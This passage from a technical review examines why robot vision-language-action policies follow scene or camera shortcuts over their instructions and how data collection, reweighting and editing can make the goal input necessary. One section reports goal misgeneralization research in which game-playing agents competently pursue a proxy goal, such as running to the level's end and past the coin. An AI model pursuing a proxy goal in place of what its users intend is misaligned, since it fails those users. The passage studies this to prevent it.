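On LIBERO-Object with exchanged positions, PSG raised the share of episodes in which the robot reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had tuned the method on some of the tested tasks and starting states. In episodes where neither the task nor the starting state had been used for tuning, the share that reached the target still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

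Strengthening the whole instruction can have the opposite effect. A method called CAG amplifies the difference between movements planned with and without the instruction, and this difference includes the effects of both pathways. In the alphabet-soup task, the robot reached the soup 5 times out of 50 with CAG, down from 21 without it. It usually grasped the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

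PSG helps only where the policy can already find the object. With PSG, π0.5 never reached the barbecue sauce in the exchanged-position test, and its attention from the sauce's name was only slightly stronger on the sauce than elsewhere. On π0, PSG produced only 6 reaches and no successes in 500 episodes. PSG also helped less when the request changed and the scene stayed the same, raising π0.5's reaching rate on LIBERO-Object from 13.0% to 23.0%.

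Distance also limited PSG, which reached half of the LIBERO-Goal targets moved more than 30 cm. Pushing the arm towards the target's true position instead raised this to 81%, but task success rose only from 13% to 18%. Steering the arm in the right direction was therefore not enough to complete most of these tasks. All the tests used one kind of robot arm in simulation.

### What decides which cue wins?

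The strongest evidence about pretraining comes from the three π models, which started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, and later trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues moved objects and measured the attention from each object's name to the object's new position in the image. In PaliGemma and in π0.5 before LIBERO training, this attention was well above the image average. In π0 and π0-FAST, it had already fallen below average before LIBERO training, so the difference arose during their earlier robot training.

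The blocking experiments support the same distinction between π0 and π0.5. It is less clear which part of π0.5's training preserved the ability. According to *APT*, π0.5's developers prevented the action module's learning signals from changing the language model and also trained it on vision-language reasoning data. No experiment here varied these two choices separately.

*APT* compares training recipes within one architecture. Training the action module on images alone before adding language raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%. Without that first stage, blocking the action module's learning signals had mixed effects, including a fall in success with unseen containers from 66% to 40%. *APT*'s explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that an untrained action module learns visual shortcuts and damages the language model's representations. The tests show that the recipe affects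 instruction following, but they used randomised layouts and new objects, so they don't show which of two redundant cues a policy will use.

The method of generating actions doesn't seem to determine whether a policy follows the instruction or the scene. π0 generates movements by flow matching and π0-FAST generates tokens, yet both followed the instruction to the old place. SmolVLA also uses flow matching but mostly followed the scene. Other differences in architecture could still matter, and the models also differ in size, pretraining and fine-tuning.

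Even policies with the same name can behave differently. Jiang and colleagues' π0.5 went for the scene's original object in most conflict trials on LIBERO-Object and for the requested one in almost all the rest. Zhang and colleagues' version usually went to a third object, which sat where the requested object used to be. Zhang and colleagues' five scenes separated the possible destinations more cleanly, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a policy that went to the requested object's old place would also have gone to third objects in some of Jiang and colleagues' trials. Details of fine-tuning may therefore affect which cue a policy follows.

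A policy may come to rely on whichever cue lowers the loss first. That would fit the results for the coloured square, the layouts and the instruction shortcut, but it remains a conjecture for these robot policies because none of the experiments tracked the competing cues during training.

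## How should demonstrations be collected so that the goal input is needed?

When the scene and the goal input both identify the task, researchers can't yet predict which one a policy will follow. Data collectors can avoid this problem by recording different goals in the same scene, so that the scene no longer identifies the task. This is hard to do at scale because the number of scene-goal combinations grows much faster than the number of scenes or goals.

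### How pooled recordings tie tasks to camera views

Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the sub-datasets in Open X-Embodiment, which come from different laboratories. They used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of features, and scored each sub-dataset's diversity as

diversity = 1 / (average of e^(−t·d²))

where d is the distance between the features of two randomly chosen images, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they spread out.

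Every sub-dataset scored far below common image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a robot dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. But the exponential in the score exaggerates such gaps. At t = 20, the value used in the comparison, doubling d² from 0.5 to 1 for every pair would multiply the score by about 22,000.

Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. A camera view can reveal which laboratory made a recording, and so narrow the task to a few possibilities.

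The same problem can arise within a single laboratory. In the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 sub-dataset, people's activity changed the background over time while the tasks were also changing, so the background became an unintended clue to the task.

### Why the shared information can stay at one bit

Xing and colleagues use a simple model to explain how pooling creates these links. Suppose two laboratories contribute equal numbers of recordings. Let u be the instruction and v the camera view, and suppose that the two vary independently within each laboratory. The strength of the link in the pooled data is

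R = 2 I(u; v) / ( H(u) + H(v) )

which is 0 if the view gives no information about the instruction and 1 if each determines the other. If the laboratories have no instructions or views in common, this becomes

R = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of the instruction and the view in each laboratory.

With one instruction and one view per laboratory, C is 0 and R is 1. With five equally likely instructions and five equally likely views per laboratory, every entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so C is 9.29 and R is about 0.30. The shared information I(u; v) is one bit in both cases, because the view always reveals the laboratory. R falls only because H(u) and H(v) are larger.

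R is therefore only a proxy for how much a policy needs the goal. A better measure is H(u | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the view. It rises from 0 to 2.32 bits in this example, so the extra instructions do help. If each laboratory instead adds four views but keeps its single instruction, R improves, falling to 0.46, even though H(u | v) stays at zero and the instruction is still redundant.

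A second formula covers laboratories that share some instructions or views:

R ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

K measures the overlap by adding, for each laboratory, the fraction of recordings that have a shared instruction and the fraction that have a shared view, so it ranges from 0 to 4. If everything is shared, K is 4 and the formula implies that R is zero.

That is too optimistic. Suppose the first laboratory uses "lift the kettle" in 90% of its recordings and, independently, the left camera in 90%. The second uses "lift the cup" and the right camera at the same rates, also independently. Both laboratories use both instructions and both cameras, so K is 4, yet R is 0.32 and the camera still predicts the instruction 82% of the time. The proof is valid if each shared instruction and view is equally common in both laboratories, but the paper doesn't state this condition. Adding a few recordings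 of each missing combination will therefore weaken the link between camera and instruction without removing it.

### Testing the idea in simulation

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues trained policies on pairs of sub-datasets made from LIBERO-Spatial. Each sub-dataset had its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions, with matching instructions. They then tested the policies with a bowl position from one sub-dataset and a camera angle from the other. People scored each trial from video, giving a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly followed the camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right task.

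Widening the range of angles in each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, made the policies rely less on the shortcut and raised their success rate from zero. This held for all three policies, including π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. Adding bowl positions to each sub-dataset helped the two policies that received instructions but not the third, which had no language input. The researchers chose angles around the point where behaviour changed, so the results show the direction of the effect but not how common it is in ordinary datasets.

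These experiments show that a policy can learn to rely on the camera angle instead of the visible position of the object. They don't show whether a policy follows its instruction. The researchers had removed the second bowl from each scene, so a policy could succeed by going to the only bowl in view.

Adding variety can also make things worse. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, so the viewpoint identified the task exactly. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, then fell to zero on the new combinations. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) similarly argues that varied environments and objects are crucial, while other kinds of diversity may matter less or even confound the policy.

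### A third object seen from both cameras

Xing and colleagues' real-robot experiment tests the goal input better because both possible targets were on the table. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right camera. They then swapped the cameras.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
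|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object made the instruction necessary, because each camera view was now paired with two possible tasks. But the new recordings still didn't show the tissue bag being moved in the right camera's view or the snack bag being moved in the left's. A policy could have fitted these recordings with the rule "move the third object if the instruction names it, otherwise move this camera's usual bag". π0 seems to have learned something more general, although the training loss didn't require it.

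This is encouraging for collectors who can't record every combination, but the experiment was small, with ten trials per condition. The policy trained with the third object also had more recordings to learn from. A run with the same number of extra recordings of the two original tasks would have shown how much of the gain came from the link between the cameras.

An image model made the artificial views by redrawing each frame as the other camera would have seen it. These views supplied the missing combinations of camera and instruction, which the third object did not. Success was lower than with the third object, perhaps because of flaws in the images, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

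Xing and colleagues also edited objects in recordings where each object had appeared with only one camera and background. They replaced the target with another object in the same place, so that the recorded movement still made sense, and added the original object elsewhere as a distractor. On the real robot, this lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. It also lowered the score in simulation, where the original policy had scored 1.0. They did not measure task success in this experiment because the edited images were too crude.

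### A grid of ten scenes and ten goals

Suppose a collector has ten scenes and ten goals, and every goal is possible in every scene. Each scene-goal pair is a cell in a ten-by-ten grid. The last column of the table assumes that all scenes are equally common and that, within each scene, the recorded goals are equally common.

| Cells recorded | Number of cells | Scenes with more than one goal | Average uncertainty about the goal, given the scene |
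|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: each scene has its own goal | 10 | 0 | 0 bits |
| L: one scene has every goal, the others share one goal | 19 | 1 | 0.33 bits |
| Staircase: each scene has its own goal and the next scene's | 19 | 9 | 0.9 bits |
| Closed staircase: the last scene also has the first goal | 20 | 10 | 1 bit |
| Full crossing | 100 | 10 | 3.32 bits |

When demonstrations cover only the diagonal, the policy never needs the goal. The L and the staircase both take 19 cells, but the goal is redundant in nine scenes with the L and in only one with the staircase. Adding one more cell to the staircase makes the goal necessary in that scene too.

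The staircase doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow every goal, because 80 or 81 cells are still empty. In the third scene, for example, a policy could do the third task when asked for it and the fourth task when asked for anything else. That rule fits the recordings perfectly, and only full crossing excludes every rule like it.

Recording every task in every scene doesn't have to take more demonstrations than recording one task per scene. With ten scenes, ten tasks and a budget of 500 demonstrations, the collector could record 50 demonstrations of a different task in each scene, or five of every task in every scene. The second plan requires more changes of task and gives the policy fewer examples of each combination, but it makes the goal input necessary in every scene.

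### Can a policy fill in the missing combinations?

Gao, Xie and colleagues compared the L, the staircase and full crossing in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024). Their grids combined environmental factors, such as table texture and object position, instead of scenes and goals. They measured effort by how many times the collector had to change a factor.

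With two factors of ten values each, the L and the staircase needed 20 changes, while full crossing needed 100. Every dataset had 100 demonstrations, so full crossing had one demonstration per combination. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the L and the staircase performed almost as well as full crossing. With five factors, where full crossing would have required at least 100,000 demonstrations, only the staircase clearly did better than choosing combinations at random.

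The researchers had a real robot put a fork in a container and varied five factors, with four values each. They recorded ten demonstrations for each of 16 combinations. After training on an L of these combinations together with BridgeData V2, the policy succeeded in 59 of 90 tests that paired familiar values in new ways. It succeeded in 28 without BridgeData V2, and in 22 with BridgeData V2 but no variation in the new recordings. In two unfamiliar kitchens, policies trained on the staircase succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, and those trained on the L succeeded in 24.

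Policies failed much more often on some combinations than on others. A policy trained on the L and BridgeData V2 succeeded in 8 of 9 tests that combined a new fork with a new table texture, but only 2 of 9 that combined a new fork position with a new table height. Fork position and table height both change the movement the robot has to make. Partial coverage is therefore riskier when a new combination requires a new movement.

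It is unclear whether these results extend to goals, because a policy can learn to ignore table texture but has to change its behaviour when the goal changes. Gao and colleagues made one preliminary attempt to treat the task as a factor. They combined the L data for putting the fork in the container with recordings of taking it out, which were all made in a single setting. The policy couldn't take the fork out in the other settings. The combined data resembles the L in the grid, since one task occurs in many settings and the other in only one. They suggest that taking the fork out also needed variation, but they didn't test this.

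### Arrange the scene before choosing the goal

The program that generates LIBERO tasks chooses an instruction first and then a layout to match. Collectors who want the policy to need the goal input can instead arrange the objects first, list the possible tasks, and draw one at random. After recording it, they can restore the same starting state and record another task. The arm should start from the same position each time, because a person who knows the goal may move the arm towards the target before recording begins.

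Each scene has to contain the objects for every candidate goal. If the kettle appears only when the instruction names it, a policy can identify the task just by seeing the kettle. Each object should also be the target in some demonstrations and a distractor in others. *T-Rex* (2026) describes a dataset with up to five distractors in a typical scene, taken from more than 210 "non-target items". If those items are never targets in other recordings, a policy could learn to ignore them and pick up the remaining object without using the instruction.

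Lighting, background, camera and operator should vary independently of the goal. If a collector records every kettle task in the morning and every cup task in the afternoon, the policy can infer the task from the daylight. Mixing the tasks within each session avoids this. Anything that is hard to vary can stay the same throughout, since the policy can't use it to tell tasks apart. Xing and colleagues recommend this kind of control, and suggest that it helps explain the success of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, whose developers held some factors fixed and varied others. Those systems differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so their success is weak evidence for the advice.

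Object positions also need to vary independently of the instruction. Otherwise a policy can learn to go to a fixed place for a given instruction, as the π models did on LIBERO-Object. *RoboFollow* (2026) has 3,750 training episodes in four scenes, with 50 episodes per task, so each scene has many tasks. But when the relative arrangement stays the same, the objects move by only 1–2 cm between episodes, so a policy could use the instruction to choose a remembered location and then make a small visual correction.

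After recording, collectors can look for clues they missed with a first-frame classifier like the one Chen, Yang and colleagues trained.

### Training with plausible distractors

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark in which each episode must have at least two feasible goals, only one of which matches the instruction. In the category tasks, the target is among five objects of other kinds. In the attribute tasks, it is among two objects of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material. The spatial tasks have two objects of the same kind, and the instruction identifies one by its position relative to a third. Other tasks require the robot to choose both an object and a destination.

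This requirement applies to each episode separately, so a dataset can meet it and still make the goal input redundant, as LIBERO-Object does. InstructMove generates many layouts and balances how often different objects appear, which makes it less likely that the scene predicts the goal.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four policies with 100 episodes per task and recorded whether the gripper came close to the requested object.

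| Policy | Category | Attribute | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 44% | 36% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 81% | 46% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76% | 76% | 50% |
| Motus | 41% | 69% | 51% |

A policy choosing at random among the candidates would reach the right one about 17% of the time in the category tasks, 33% in the attribute tasks and 50% in the spatial tasks. None of the policies clearly beat chance on the spatial tasks, even though the training data made the spatial words necessary. Making the goal necessary pushes a policy to learn it, but 100 episodes may be too few to learn what "behind" or "left of" means.

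In 100 category scenes with unfamiliar objects, π0.5 reached the requested object 74% of the time. When the researchers kept the scene but named a different object, it reached that one 72% of the time, so its choice clearly depended on the instruction. With an empty instruction, it still reached for some object in every trial, so needing the goal to choose a target during training didn't teach it to wait for a goal. The study had no comparison policy trained without the distractors, so we can't tell how much of the instruction following came from the data design.

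The researchers also used simulated demonstrations to train π0.5 for a real robot, which had to find one of five targets among at least five similar distractors. The robot reached the target in 19 of 50 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations and in 26 after training on 200 simulated ones, a difference that could be chance. After training on 2,000 simulated and 200 real demonstrations, it reached the target in 34. Simulation may therefore be a practical way to cover many combinations, although the improvement could also come from the larger number of demonstrations.

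### Recording many tasks without resetting the scene

Some older datasets have many goals per scene because their collectors let people move from one task to the next. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) has four simulated desks that all allow the same 34 tasks. Three people spent 24 hours moving blocks, opening drawers and pressing switches, without being told what the later tasks would be. The instructions for blocks of different colours are also similar, so the policy has to work out which block the user means.

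*Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) used a real board with the same eight blocks throughout. Ten operators recorded about 2,700 hours of continuous movement, and other people later marked useful segments and described them as commands. The training set had 299,000 demonstrations and 87,000 different instructions. A policy trained on it had an estimated success rate of 93.5% on those instructions.

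This approach saves the time spent resetting the scene but shifts some of the work to labelling. Lynch and colleagues had 16 times as many annotators as robots, yet labelling was still their main bottleneck. The labelled segments covered only 18% of the recorded time.

With continuous recording, some goals are still more likely than others at a given moment. Mees and colleagues note that some tasks occur less often because another task has to come first. When a block is already in the gripper, for instance, "place the block" is much more likely than "open the drawer". A segment may also begin when the arm is already moving towards its target, which can reveal the task.

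### What the extra goals cost

Recent datasets often add variety without giving a scene a second goal. *RoboPRO* (2026) provides 100 uncluttered and 100 cluttered demonstrations for each of 80 tasks, and 20 paraphrases of each instruction. *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses DROID recordings, most of which have three instructions each. Paraphrases can help a policy cope with unfamiliar wording, but they all ask for the same action. Most of the 1,139 objects in *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) appear in several types of task. This weakens the link between an object and an action, but the tasks may still take place in different scenes.

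Other projects record demonstrations of different goals from the same starting state. *HapTile* (2026) describes a real-robot dataset in which each task has two possible end states and the instruction specifies which to produce. It has only 30 to 60 demonstrations per task, so adding a second goal doesn't have to require a huge dataset. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) introduces RoboTwin-IF, a simulated collection for two-armed robots in which several goals are possible from each starting state. It includes pairs of instructions that differ in just one respect, and the scene looks the same for both, so only the instruction identifies the goal.

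Each added goal can also reduce the number of usable scenes. In *RoboInF* (2026), the collection program discards a scene as soon as its expert controller fails at any instruction. If the expert succeeded 90% of the time and its failures were independent, 66% of scenes with four instructions would be kept, but only 35% of scenes with ten. This rule ensures that every instruction in a kept scene is feasible, but it also favours easy scenes.

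Full crossing, in which every object is demonstrated with every place, soon becomes impractical when there are many of both. *Splat2Act* (2026) combines 556 objects with 852 surfaces and containers in scanned rooms, giving 473,712 possible pairs. Recording 24 arrangements of each pair would take about 45,700 hours. The researchers collected 68,021 demonstrations instead.

The work of collecting demonstrations on a real robot depends on more than their number. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also counts setup, calibration, resets and rejected recordings, and argues that demonstrations are most useful when they cover something new. Recording a second goal in an existing scene avoids some of the setup. *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple* (2026) does this for a policy that takes its goal from a human demonstration. The collectors record several tasks in one scene, then make a small change,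 such as moving an object or adjusting the light, and eventually move to a new scene.

When money is short, it is sensible to give every scene at least two goals before giving any scene ten, so that the policy needs the goal input in every scene. Gao and colleagues' results for the staircase indirectly lend this some support. No experiment here compared the staircase, the L and full crossing as ways to combine scenes and goals using the same number of demonstrations.

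### When only one task makes sense

Some starting states allow only one sensible task. A robot can't close a drawer that is already closed, or take a fork out of an empty container. Collectors don't need to invent impossible goals for these scenes, because positivity applies only to valid goals. A policy that ignores the instruction will still act correctly in these scenes, as long as someone wants the task done.

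A small change to the starting state often makes a second goal possible. If a drawer begins half open, "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" are both valid. If a fork is in a container and a spoon is beside it, the robot could take out the fork or put in the spoon. Such scenes are more useful for teaching a policy to follow instructions, though they may be less common in real kitchens.

Collectors also have to consider how the scene might change after training. A hob with only a kettle on it may offer one sensible task, but somebody could later put a cup there. Recording many goals in other scenes may not prepare the robot for this, since Xie and Alanwar's policy learned to follow instructions on LIBERO-Goal but didn't carry that over to LIBERO-Object. If the robot is likely to encounter both objects on the hob, the safest plan is to record both tasks there.

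## How many disambiguating examples does it take?

Recording several goals in every scene is expensive, so collectors need to know how few disambiguating examples are enough. In a simple linear model, any share above zero is eventually enough, but a smaller share requires longer training. In video games, ordinary training has needed about 1% to 10%, and methods that seek out these examples have needed far fewer. There is much less evidence from robots.

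### The two-cue model with exceptions

In the earlier linear model with two cues, the scene cue was always right. Suppose instead that it is wrong in a fraction p of the examples, where its value is −3y instead of 3y and the goal cue is still y. For any p above zero, only the weights w_scene = 0 and w_goal = 1 make no errors.

How fast training gets there depends on three averages. The scene cue squared averages 9, the goal cue squared averages 1, and their product averages 3(1 − 2p). These form the covariance matrix of the inputs, with rows (9, 3(1 − 2p)) and (3(1 − 2p), 1). Gradient descent on squared error corrects the weights separately along two perpendicular directions, at speeds proportional to the matrix's eigenvalues, which solve

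λ² − 10λ + 36p(1 − p) = 0

λ = 5 ± √(25 − 36p(1 − p))

At p = 5%, the eigenvalues are 9.83 and 0.174, so learning is about 56 times as fast along one direction as along the other. The fast direction is close to (3, 1), and both weights grow along it. The slow direction raises the goal weight and lowers the scene weight.

The table assumes that both weights start at zero, where the loss is 1, and that the learning rate is 0.05.

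| Share of exceptions (p) | Fast speed ÷ slow speed | Loss left once the fast direction has converged | Steps until the model follows the goal in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,779 | 0.003 | About 1,630 |
| 1% | 279 | 0.03 | 163 |
| 5% | 56 | 0.16 | 32 |
| 20% | 15 | 0.59 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 | 1 |

When disambiguating examples are rare, making them ten times rarer means the model takes about ten times as long to learn to follow the goal input. When they make up 1% of the training data, the loss has already fallen by 97% while the model still follows the scene every time the scene and the goal conflict, so an engineer who watched only the loss might stop training too early.

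*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a similar pattern in neural networks. They learned the core feature, which determines the label, more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The spurious feature's gradient was larger than the core feature's only when this correlation exceeded a threshold. In the two-cue model, the scene weight likewise gets the larger first gradient only if the scene is wrong in less than a third of the examples.

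The linear model is optimistic in one respect, because it can't memorise its exceptions as a large network can. Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did this. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, training on them no longer teaches it to use the goal input.

### A coin that is usually at the end

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. This is an early case of a layout predicting the goal, although the agent sees only the screen and has no separate goal input. The agent got the same reward for reaching the coin whether it was looking for the coin or just running right.

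The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of coins the agents missed, and doing it in more levels reduced the number further.

Agents can also hit a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, an agent trained only with coins at the end collected 59.13% of coins that had been moved. But a baseline that chose at random among rightward moves did almost as well, differing by only 3.63%. Langosco and colleagues accounted for these accidental hits by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it.

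The position of the exceptions matters as well as their number. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. Agents found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Less variation was enough in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level and then found them anywhere.

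In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller shares of what they call distinguishing levels, where an agent that pursues the wrong goal can lose reward. They used three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in a corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and touching the dish without the cheese ends the episode. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce, so it can learn to collect keys for their own sake.

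With a fixed mix of levels, agents in the corner and key games pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The agents that pursued the wrong goal did so competently on distinguishing levels and still did well on ordinary ones, so the problem wasn't a general lack of skill.

A theorem in the same paper explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may have no effect. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training could produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and nobody knows ε for a real training run.

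Percentages from games also don't translate directly into robot demonstrations. In CoinRun, 2% meant about 2,000 different levels. A run of the corner game lasts 200 million steps, with a new maze every 128 steps, so it covers about 1.6 million mazes, and 1% of those is roughly 16,000. In a robot dataset of 500 demonstrations, 2% would be only ten exceptions.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

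Instead of adding distinguishing levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had an adversary search for them. For each level, the adversary estimates the agent's regret,

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

and trains the agent on the levels where this is highest. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary favours the exceptions.

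Minimax regret training aims to minimize an agent's worst-case regret. If the agent can see the whole level, the best possible agent has zero regret on every level. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, however rare the exceptions were at first. This guarantee assumes an ideal adversary that can reach every level.

The researchers tested two practical versions. One stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them, and the other also makes small random edits to them. In the corner game, both worked when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. When given the true best return for each level, the editing version worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

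Without the true best return, the adversary has to estimate regret from the highest return the agent has achieved so far. This failed badly in the key game, where ordinary training did better than the editing version. Chests are scarce in the game's distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance and the adversary underestimated the agent's regret.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret also failed. In the corner game, the adversary filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which the agent couldn't reach the cheese. These mazes were difficult, but they couldn't teach the agent anything about its goal.

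The adversary also needs some distinguishing levels. When the original levels included none, the method succeeded only if the edits could move the cheese out of the corner or change the numbers of keys and chests. In robot imitation, somebody must also demonstrate the task in each new scene before it can be used for training.

### Giving rare examples more weight

If a dataset already contains exceptions, the loss can count them more heavily. In the two-cue model with 5% exceptions, counting each one 19 times has the same effect as raising p to 50%. The model then follows the goal after one step instead of 32.

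Research on image classifiers measures such methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and misleading cue the classifier handles worst. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) varies the share of coloured digits whose cue conflicts with their label. With its reweighting method, worst-group accuracy was 98.4% when 20% of examples conflicted, 97.3% at 5% and 95.1% at 1%. The researchers removed all label noise for this test, which probably made it easier, because a mislabelled image can look like a conflicting example.

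Reweighting doesn't always require someone to label the exceptions. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to detect them in Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. Retraining with more weight on the detected images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The method flagged about twice as many images as it should have, but this did little harm. The result comes from one dataset and one training run.

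*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares established methods on the same photographs. Weighting the groups using known group labels gave 87.6%, and Group DRO, which repeatedly shifts weight to the group with the highest loss, gave 91.4%. JTT, which trains a first model and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, reached 86.7% without group labels for the training images.

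A robot team could try something similar with a goal-blind policy. The demonstrations that policy predicts worst should include many of the disambiguating ones, but they would also include clumsy ones, so somebody would have to check them.

Another approach is to discard examples until the groups are equal in size. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a method that retrains only a network's last layer on such a balanced set. The drawback of balancing this way is that every group must be cut to the size of the smallest. If 1,000 demonstrations cover two scenes and two goals, and each of the two rare combinations has 25 demonstrations, the balanced set contains only 100.

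Removing data has helped a real robot. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm learned two ways of taking a book from a shelf, each of which occurred more often with a particular background colour. With a white background, the arm often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book was on top, and the top book fell. The researchers identified the demonstrations that contributed to these failures and filtered out half of the dataset, which raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. The robot had no instruction to follow, so this shows that rebalancing can weaken a visual shortcut, but not that it makes a policy use its goal input.

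No weighting scheme can help with a combination that nobody recorded. If there is only one demonstration of a combination, giving it more weight repeats the same movement, which the policy may memorise.

### Exceptions in robot data

The closest test with a language-conditioned robot is in *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026). They took LIBERO layouts and added new tasks that start from the same state as the original task. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five of these new tasks, together with either one original task or all 40.

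The policy succeeded in 14 of 50 trials (28%) on the new tasks when trained with one original task, but in 2 of 50 (4%) when trained with 40. If every task had about the same number of demonstrations, the new tasks' share of the training data fell from five sixths to one ninth. Both runs had 200,000 training steps, so the second policy trained much less on each new task. Hou and Zhao call this a dilution effect.

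Another of their runs suggests that dilution isn't the whole explanation. When they trained on only 16 new tasks, the policy succeeded in 6.2% of trials, down from 26.2% before this training. There were no original tasks to dilute the new ones, so the policy must have had some other difficulty, such as learning the movements. Hou and Zhao also counted only successes, so their results don't show how often the robot did the original task instead.

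*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes real-robot data with a similar imbalance. Each scene had 20 demonstrations of a familiar task and one for each less familiar instruction. With two less familiar instructions, exceptions would make up 9% of a scene's demonstrations. That share would have been more than enough in CoinRun, but here it meant only one example of each alternative, and π0.5 still sometimes did the wrong task after training on this data.

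None of these robot experiments varied the share of disambiguating examples while keeping the tasks and the amount of training the same. Xing and colleagues also weakened a camera shortcut by adding a third object, but they didn't test how few recordings of it would have been enough.

### Why there is no single percentage

A stronger misleading cue takes more disambiguating examples to overcome. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish game, the agent normally saw six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With only one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when a small share of the examples were disambiguating, but adding copies of the dish's position made it much less robust. Similarly, if the scene and goal cues in the two-cue model are the same size, the model follows the goal from the first step for any p above zero.

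Longer training can partly make up for a small share of distinguishing levels. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% of them gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

The choice of model also matters, but a larger model isn't necessarily safer. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each always filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, SmolVLA never followed the misleading one, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. Replacing its vision-language model with PaliGemma, the one π0 uses, produced the SmolVLA variant most prone to the shortcut. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best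 general benchmark scores of the models tested, also followed the viewpoint often.

SmolVLA isn't robust to every cue. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it mostly followed the scene. A share of exceptions that works for one model and one cue may therefore be too small for another. Collectors can check whether their share is large enough by training a policy on a pilot dataset and running conflict tests. If the policy fails but the dataset has enough different exceptions to learn from, they can give those exceptions more weight, which takes less work than recording new ones.

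## Can existing data be relabelled or edited so that the goal matters?

Recording new disambiguating examples is expensive, so several groups have tried to make them by relabelling or editing existing recordings. Whether this works depends on what they change.

Rewording the instruction isn't enough to make the goal matter. Suppose a program rewrites "lift the kettle" in 20 ways and the hob recordings use each version equally often. The scene no longer predicts the exact words, which have an uncertainty of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. But every version goes with the same movement, so a policy that ignores the words still makes no errors. Labelling those recordings "lift the cup" would be worse, because it would teach the robot to lift the kettle when someone asks for the cup.

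A policy needs the goal input only when the data contain similar scenes in which different goals are paired with different actions. The information the goal adds about the action, I(A; G | S), can't exceed H(A | S), the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the scene. Relabelling the goals doesn't change H(A | S), so it can't help if every recording at the hob shows the same movement. The random keys that Rajendran and colleagues used in meta-learning avoid this limit because they change the correct answers too.

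| Method | Goal | Action | Image | Can it make the goal necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Same | Recorded | Recorded | No |
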